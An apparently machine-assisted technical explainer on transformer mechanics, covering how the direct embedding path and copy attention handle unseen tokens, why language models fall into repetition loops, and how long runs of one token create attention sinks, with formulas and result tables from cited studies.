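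The unembedding is the transpose of the embedding, and the value-output matrix is the identity. If the trigger and its answer appear together C times, and the head attends to each match with strength λ, the answer gets a logit of λC and all other tokens get zero. Its probability is therefore

exp(λC) / (exp(λC) + N − 1)

for a vocabulary of N tokens. The formula doesn't depend on which token the answer is, so it holds equally for a word that was never an answer in training. An identity matrix passes on any vector, whereas a learned matrix is only sure to pass on the directions that training has used. The guarantee does need ideal embeddings. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang keep them fixed and exactly perpendicular, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens.

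### Copy attention

In a deep model, an embedding has to pass through many layers to reach the output, and MLPs may change it on the way. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, added a shortcut they call copy attention. These extra heads choose positions from the stream in the usual way, but instead of reading the stream there, they take the tokens' original embeddings and add them just before the final normalisation. At position n, and leaving out normalisation, they add

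Σ_k A(n, k) · W_U W_E x_k

to the logits. This is the direct path's matrix, applied to whichever tokens the heads attend to.

The researchers tested it on logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and rules, such as "A" and "if A then B", and the model must decide whether another statement follows. It writes out its reasoning one step at a time, so it has to copy the symbols. The models had 10 layers, tied embeddings and 60 to 75 million parameters, and trained on between 150 and 9,600 different symbols. Another 100 tokens never appeared in training. They used these either for the queried symbol alone or for every symbol in the problem.

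The standard model solved problems with familiar symbols but failed when a problem contained even one unseen symbol. In its written reasoning, it ignored the unseen symbol or replaced it with a familiar one, and it usually answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

With copy attention, a model could learn to copy a single unseen symbol if it had trained on many others. Early in training, the models with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols all copied the unseen one, but only the model with 9,600 kept this ability. When every symbol was unseen, copy attention failed regardless of how many symbols the model had trained on.

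Lazić and colleagues attribute much of this second failure to a collapse of the unseen tokens' vectors, which become nearly identical during training. Suppose a head attends only to an unseen token D, and another unseen token's vector has the same length as D's and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. The other token then gets 90% of D's logit. For D to get 99% of the two tokens' combined probability, its logit must be about 46, compared with about 4.6 if the vectors were perpendicular. The collapse also makes it harder for attention to select the right token, because the same vectors serve as input.

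They prove that the vectors u_i and u_j of two unseen tokens can draw together under gradient descent with weight decay. If u_i′ and u_j′ are the vectors after one step, then

‖u_j′ − u_i′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + η r² p) · ‖u_j − u_i‖

where λ is now the strength of the weight decay, r is the greatest length of the final stream vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. The distance shrinks whenever r²p is less than λ. With the experiments' λ of 0.001 and width of 1,024, normalised vectors have an r² of about 1,024, so p has to be below about one in a million. A model that has learned never to predict these tokens can meet this condition.

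The bound doesn't fully explain the collapse. At the experiments' highest learning rate of 0.0001, the term λη would shrink the distance by only about 0.5% over 50,000 steps. Even in a run with no weight decay, the unseen vectors became much more alike than the seen ones. The shared push from the softmax is a more likely cause in that run, because it can make the vectors point the same way without removing the differences between them. The proof also doesn't cover the variant of Adam that the experiments used.

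If collapse is the problem, preventing it should help. The researchers tried leaving the embeddings at their random starting values, and resetting them to new random values every 100 steps.

| Treatment of embeddings | Standard model on unseen symbols | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | fails | works for one unseen symbol after training on 9,600, fails if all are unseen |
| Frozen at the start | works | works, with higher accuracy |
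| Reset throughout training | works if trained on enough symbols | works |
| Reset only during the first 10,000 steps | fails after the resets stop | works except with the fewest training symbols |

The standard model succeeded with frozen embeddings, so copying an unseen token doesn't strictly require a shortcut. Its layers can learn to pass on an arbitrary vector if they can't rely on particular embeddings. In the last row, the unseen vectors collapsed again, to a cosine of about 0.9, after the resets stopped, but the model with copy attention still distinguished the symbols. The researchers suggest that it could do this because it attended sharply to single tokens.

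Neither treatment of the embeddings is an easy fix for a general language model. On ordinary web text, small models with frozen embeddings had a considerably higher loss than models with trained ones, while copy attention lowered the loss slightly.

The collapse also occurs in Gemma 3, a family of open models with tied embeddings and 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues compared the average cosine between unused tokens with the average between 100 randomly chosen used ones:

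| Gemma 3 model | Width | Unused tokens | Used tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

They then trained the smallest of these models further on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or English adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. The collapse may account for part of this delay, but letters and adjectives also start with embeddings that the model's layers were already trained to use. Giving the unused tokens random vectors before training would separate the two explanations.

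### Copying rare tokens and longer sequences

To copy from earlier text, a transformer must also find the right position, and its rule for finding it can fail on unfamiliar text even if the output step works. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tested whether small transformers learn a general copying rule or only patterns specific to their training data.

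Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64. Each training sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice, with random tokens around both copies, and some tokens were much more common than others. In the test sequences, all tokens were equally likely and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long. The models had attention layers with one head each, no MLPs and a width of 64.

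At first, a two-layer model learned only which tokens were common. This helped on the training distribution but not on the test data. Around step 2,000, its errors on both fell abruptly. A one-layer model never made this improvement. After 20,000 steps, its predictions almost exactly matched the overall token frequencies, whatever came earlier in the sequence.

Song and colleagues found that the two-layer model had formed a previous-token head in its first layer and an induction head in its second. They also multiplied the matrix the first head uses to write by the matrix the second head uses to compare positions. When the errors fell, this product developed a strong diagonal and resembled a multiple of the identity plus noise.

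An identity-like product compares two embeddings directly, so it can match a token with an earlier copy of itself even if that token was rare in training. It plays the same role in finding a token that b plays in outputting one. But all 64 test tokens also occurred in training, so the experiment shows that the rule extends to new frequencies and longer segments, but not whether it extends to untrained embeddings.

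The model needed varied examples to learn the rule. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool, models trained on pools of fewer than about 740 segments failed to generalise within 20,000 steps. They could memorise the segments instead. Lazić and colleagues' logic models likewise needed many different symbols to keep copying an unseen one. In both cases, a model can do well on a small set of examples by using rules for particular tokens, so treating all tokens alike becomes worthwhile only when the set is large.

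## Does the direct path make language models repeat themselves in loops?

A zero-layer transformer that always outputs its top prediction must end up in a loop. Large language models also get stuck in loops, repeating anything from one token to a whole paragraph. Their loops depend on text before the current token, which the direct path can't use. Most of the published evidence points to attention heads and MLP neurons as the cause.

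### Loops in a zero-layer model

Researchers call it greedy decoding when a model outputs its top prediction at every step. In a zero-layer model, greedy decoding gives each token one fixed successor:

f(a) = the token j with the highest score z_ja

Text that starts with token a therefore continues with f(a), f(f(a)) and so on. The vocabulary has only V tokens, so some token must recur within V steps. From then on, the text repeats whatever followed that token the first time.

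In the four-token language from earlier, "very" leads to "good", "good" leads to "the", and "the" leads back to "good". Text that starts with any of these three ends up alternating between "good" and "the" forever. "Ha" leads to itself, which is a cycle of length one. A token forms such a cycle exactly when its self-logit is the highest score in its column.

The "good the" loop comes from two off-diagonal entries, so it doesn't need a high self-logit. A direct path that strongly discourages immediate repetition can still produce longer loops. (A tied zero-layer model without an output bias can only end in cycles of length one, for the reason given earlier.)

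If each token's successor were chosen at random, a model with a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens would reach its first repeat after an average of about √(πV/2) ≈ 280 tokens. Real bigram tables should lead to a loop sooner, because many tokens share a few common successors.

A model can also sample, which means drawing each next token at random according to its probabilities. If p is the probability that a token follows itself, a run of that token has exactly n tokens with probability p^(n−1)(1 − p), and its average length is

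1 / (1 − p)

For p = 0.6, the average run is 2.5 tokens, and only about one run in 27,000 is longer than 20 tokens. For p = 0.99, the average run is 100 tokens.

Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, dividing all logits by that number before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the repeat probability of "ha" from 0.6 to 0.86 and its average run from 2.5 to 7 tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding and the run never ends. A well-trained zero-layer model sampled at a temperature of 1 repeats tokens about as often as its training text does, so the decoding rule causes its endless loops, not wrong self-logits.

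### Trained models with a two-token window

A full transformer reads many tokens, so greedy decoding doesn't give each token a fixed successor. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) brought trained models closer to the zero-layer case by showing them only the last two tokens. At each step, the model's top prediction joined the window and the older token dropped out. The experiment started from 96 random token pairs in each of 17 models.

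In eight models, at least 30% of the starts ended in a token that repeated itself forever, and at least 30% reached the same final token. But when Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the share of starts ending in a self-repeating token fell to zero in four of the six models tested. The extra context would have made no difference if the direct path alone chose the next token.

The results for two model families trained on the same text, a collection called the Pile, also fit poorly with a direct-path explanation:

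| Model | Starts that reach the most common final token | Starts that end in a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 45.3% | 45.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 46.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 59.4% | 3.6% |

The newline was the most common final token in every model except GPT-Neo-125M. GPT-2 large repeated the same token after Chang and Bergen deleted its bigram subnetwork. In the two larger GPT-Neo models, more than half of the starts led to a newline, but almost none stayed there.

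In the census, Pythia repeated the newline more readily than GPT-Neo, the opposite of what one might expect from the raw direct path alone. GPT-Neo has tied embeddings, so the newline's raw self-logit can't be negative, while Pythia has separate matrices and an average raw self-logit close to zero. The comparison shows that a positive self-logit is a poor guide to whether the whole model repeats a token. It doesn't show what causes the difference, because the two families differ in other ways too.

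Vera Zúñiga also tested an explanation based on bigrams. Fu and colleagues argued in 2021 that text generation falls into loops because of words with high inflow, which is the sum of a word's bigram probabilities after every possible preceding word:

inflow(j) = Σ_i p(j|i)

This is a row sum of the table that an ideal zero-layer model learns, so the theory comes close to implying that the direct path causes loops. The census did not support this explanation. Twelve of the 13 models ended at tokens in the top tenth by inflow, but common tokens have a high inflow simply because they are common. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the final token had an unusually high inflow in only one model. The median model's final token ranked at the 32nd percentile of its group, below the 50th percentile expected by chance.

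### Does each repeat make the next more likely?

The direct path's output doesn't depend on how often a token has already repeated, so we can test whether this path causes loops in larger models. Let r_n be the probability that a token appears again after n consecutive copies. If the direct path alone causes the repetition, r_n doesn't change with n, apart from the effects of normalisation and position vectors. If r_n grows with n, some other part of the model is responding to the earlier copies.

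If r_n rises from 5% to 90%, for example, the log-odds of a repeat rise from −2.9 to +2.2, so the earlier copies have added about 5.1 to the token's logit relative to its competitors. The direct path may still have contributed to the initial 5%, so the test measures how much the context adds but not how strong the direct path is.

Averaging over different tokens can make the chance of a repeat seem to grow with each copy when it doesn't. If half of all tokens repeat with a probability of 20% and the other half with 90%, the average chance of a repeat after one copy is 55%. Among runs that have already repeated five times, nearly all belong to the second group, so the average is 90%, although no token's own chance has changed. The test therefore has to follow the same tokens throughout. Replacing the earlier copies with unrelated tokens, while keeping the last token and the length of the text,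 would also give a baseline for the effects of position and normalisation.

Researchers have known for years that repeated phrases and sentences show this kind of growth. *DharmaOCR* (2026) credits Holtzman and colleagues with showing that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. Xu and colleagues named the effect self-reinforcement in 2022.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, measured how often three Pythia models fall into loops. They cut sentences from the Pile to 50 characters and let each model continue greedily for up to 300 tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model looped after 82.5% of 16,000 sentences. On smaller samples, the rates were 98.9% for the 70-million-parameter model and 83.1% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

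They then compared two ways of starting the same loop. "Natural" prompts were ordinary text that had led the model into a loop. "In-context" prompts contained only two copies of the looping sequence. In both cases, the average probability of the looping tokens rose from one cycle to the next. It started high after natural prompts, but in the in-context case it started much lower and rose steeply once the text contained two copies.

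A zero-layer model can't show this rise. Pooling is also unlikely to explain it. Mahaut and Franzon selected loops that persisted, so short loops didn't drop out partway through.

The wording of the loops is further evidence that they depend on more than the current token. In one example, the model kept writing that "the ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes". The word "complexes" is followed by "are" the first time and by a full stop the second time. Greedy decoding from the current token alone can't produce this loop, because it would always follow "complexes" with the same token. Loops in the two larger models averaged about 25 tokens, which is long enough for a word to appear twice with different continuations.

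Mahaut and Franzon left out loops of a single token, so these results don't settle what happens with immediate repetition. Measuring r_n token by token in runs such as "ha ha ha" would test the self-logits more directly.

### Attention heads that sustain loops

Models may learn to loop from repetitive training text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found a strong correlation across five datasets between repetition in the training text and repetition in the output. A zero-layer model would show the same correlation, since it learns its repeat probabilities from the text. But the study also reduced repetition substantially by blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training. This suggests that attention causes much of the repetition, although the change in training could have altered what the direct path learned.

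To see which heads favour a loop, Mahaut and Franzon applied a version of the tuned lens to each head's output and compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with the highest score among the other tokens. Two heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured the loop after both kinds of prompt. After natural prompts, these heads reached full strength only at the second cycle, when the text contained enough repetition to copy from.

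Other heads responded to only one kind of prompt. After natural prompts, many heads each contributed somewhat to the loop. After in-context prompts, most heads had little effect, a few promoted the loop, and a growing number promoted leaving it. Under sampling, with several copies in the prompt, in-context loops kept almost the same wording, while natural loops often continued with new wording.

Mahaut and Franzon conclude that several mechanisms can sustain the same loop. They measured which tokens the attention heads favour, but didn't switch any heads off. Their measurements also leave out the direct path and the MLP layers, so they can't show how much of the total support for a loop comes from attention.

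Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attribute repetition more directly to induction heads in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, but one of them withdrew the paper in December 2025. They asked Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models to repeat a token a set number of times, from 2 to 512. The models tended to overshoot, and often failed to stop when the target was large.

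In Qwen2.5-7B, the 2% of heads that mattered most in a copying task had a growing share of all the heads' influence during these runs. Wang and colleagues then divided the output of these heads by log(t + 2), where t is the generation step, and the runaway repetition stopped. Perplexity on other text rose only from 2.21 to 2.25.

Even apart from the withdrawal, the results are hard to interpret. According to the text, the corrected model could follow requests for up to 512 repetitions, but a table lists 118.9 repetitions for a target of 512. The influence measure also compares attention heads only with one another, so it does not measure how much the direct path contributes.

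An independent project on GPT-2 small, *Ablating induction heads leads to an increase in local repetition*, found the opposite effect. Disabling the top six induction heads raised a measure of repeated tokens within short windows by 0.3065, while disabling other heads chosen at random lowered it by 0.0170. The increase was largest with about four heads disabled and was smaller in GPT-2 medium.

In the project's first example, the damaged model continued "The capital of India is" with "India". The current token there is "is", so the model was copying from earlier text. The result therefore does not clearly favour the direct path, even though that path remains when the heads are disabled. Other copying heads could have produced the repetition. Some of the disabled heads may also have been suppressing repetition, as the heads in *Copy Suppression* do. The project and the withdrawn paper studied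 different models and different kinds of repetition, so both could be right about their own cases.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that loops became less severe as models grew and instruction tuning improved, but returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops of repeated statements often begin after reflective phrases, when attention concentrates on tokens where the model was uncertain. It found different triggers for loops of numbers.

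### Neurons and features

Some researchers have stopped loops by changing a few MLP neurons. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) studied four models of the Gemma 4 family. In the smallest, E2B, changing one neuron removed every loop in the original set of prompts, though a two-neuron version lowered a benchmark score less. Stopping loops required changing three of the 430,080 neurons in E4B and 1,062 neurons in the 31-billion-parameter model. In the 26-billion-parameter model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, the researchers changed three experts.

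These edits don't change W_E or W_U, so they left the direct path's matrix unchanged. The direct path alone wasn't enough to keep the loops going. It could still have contributed to them, because weakening another contributor may be enough for a different token to rank first.

Neurons may also pass on a signal that starts in attention. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), neurons in middle layers tend to detect repetition, and those in top layers tend to reproduce the earlier text, often by amplifying what induction heads have copied. In one example from *Repetition Neurons* (2024), switching such neurons off reduced repetition in Gemma-2B. In the study's English models, switching them off only moderately harmed ordinary predictions, but switching them on made those predictions much worse.

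In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for patterns of activity instead of single neurons. These networks break a model's internal vector into a small number of active "features", each with its own direction. To choose which layers to search, they gave the models prompts like "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer raised the score of "Jack" relative to "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most.

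This comparison is close to a test of immediate repetition, because "Jack" is also the current token. The direct path's part of the difference is

(u_Jack − u_Jackson) · e_Jack / σ

where u and e are again a token's output vector and embedding and σ is the scale of the final normalisation. One could compare this term with what each layer adds, and track whether the layers' share grows as "Jack" repeats.

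Yao and colleagues then strengthened the features that produced the most repetition, and separately switched them off. Their repeat score is higher when more words in a text occur more than once. On questions that ask for lists, the scores were:

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Repetition features strengthened | Other features strengthened | Repetition features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
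| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Repetition increases when the features are strengthened partly because Yao and colleagues selected features that produced a high repeat score when strengthened. The drop in repetition when the features are switched off is better evidence that they contribute to it in normal use. That drop was large in GPT-2 and Llama but small in Gemma. On two other sets of questions, where the models repeated less to begin with, switching the features off changed little.

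### Why long runs break off

A model can also fail in the opposite way. When asked to repeat one word many times, it may stop and write unrelated text. Given the word "as" 50 times, Pythia-12B began to explain 3D printing in words close to those on a website in its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to the way models treat the first token of a text.

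In many transformers, the first token receives a large share of attention regardless of which token it is, and is called an attention sink. It seems to absorb attention that a head doesn't need to place elsewhere. In Llama-2, heads in the first attention layer attend more to tokens unlike the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, which marks it as the first. A neuron in an early MLP layer detects this mark and adds a very long vector to the residual stream, which then attracts attention in later layers.

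A long run of one token produces the same mark. Suppose that a text has k tokens of other material followed by n copies of a token with the vector v. Attention at the last copy takes a weighted average of all the vectors:

Σ_j α_j v_j = v + Σ_{j≤k} α_j (v_j − v)

Here α_j is the attention weight of position j, and the sum on the right covers only the other tokens. Their total weight shrinks roughly in proportion to k/n. With 10 other tokens, 1,000 copies and equal attention to each, it is about 1%. The average therefore approaches v, which is also what attention returns when the token appears alone. Yona and colleagues prove that the same convergence holds through all the layers as n grows without limit.

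The direct path doesn't help the model tell the two texts apart, because the current token is the same in both. The proof requires position information to affect only where heads attend, as in Llama and Mistral. It doesn't cover GPT-2, which adds a different position vector to each copy.

The number of repeats needed to create a sink varied between models:

| Model | Repeats needed | Layer, counting from 0 | Neurons involved |
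|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 |

Switching these neurons off shortened the vectors of both the first token and the repeated ones. Yona and colleagues also wrote a patch that doesn't change the first token. It records the neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low, and sets the activity to that value at every later position. In their sample outputs, the patch stopped the model from drifting into unrelated text, but they report no success rate.

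They call the patch's effect on five standard benchmarks negligible. Scores changed by −0.18 to +0.97 points in Llama-2 and by −1.83 to +0.26 in Llama-1. Mistral's scores fell by 0.48 to 1.11 points on each of the five.

The failure can occur without exact repetition. In Llama-2, the two-token input "Sch Com" also produced unusually long vectors, because the same first-layer head handles both tokens and treats them as alike. Long runs of "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't create sinks in that model, so repetition doesn't always cause the failure.

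The way Llama-2's first layer recognises the first token was not found in the other models, but related effects are widespread. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found unusually large activations at the first position in nearly all the models it examined. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that when the input is one repeated token, every position in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM resembles a sink.

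In the models the proof covers, self-reinforcement also can't last through these extremely long runs. Earlier copies may make another repeat more likely at first, but as the run grows, the chance of a repeat approaches the chance after a single copy with no text before it. In the limit, the full transformer's prediction depends only on the current token, as a zero-layer model's does, though the transformer still uses all of its layers to compute it.
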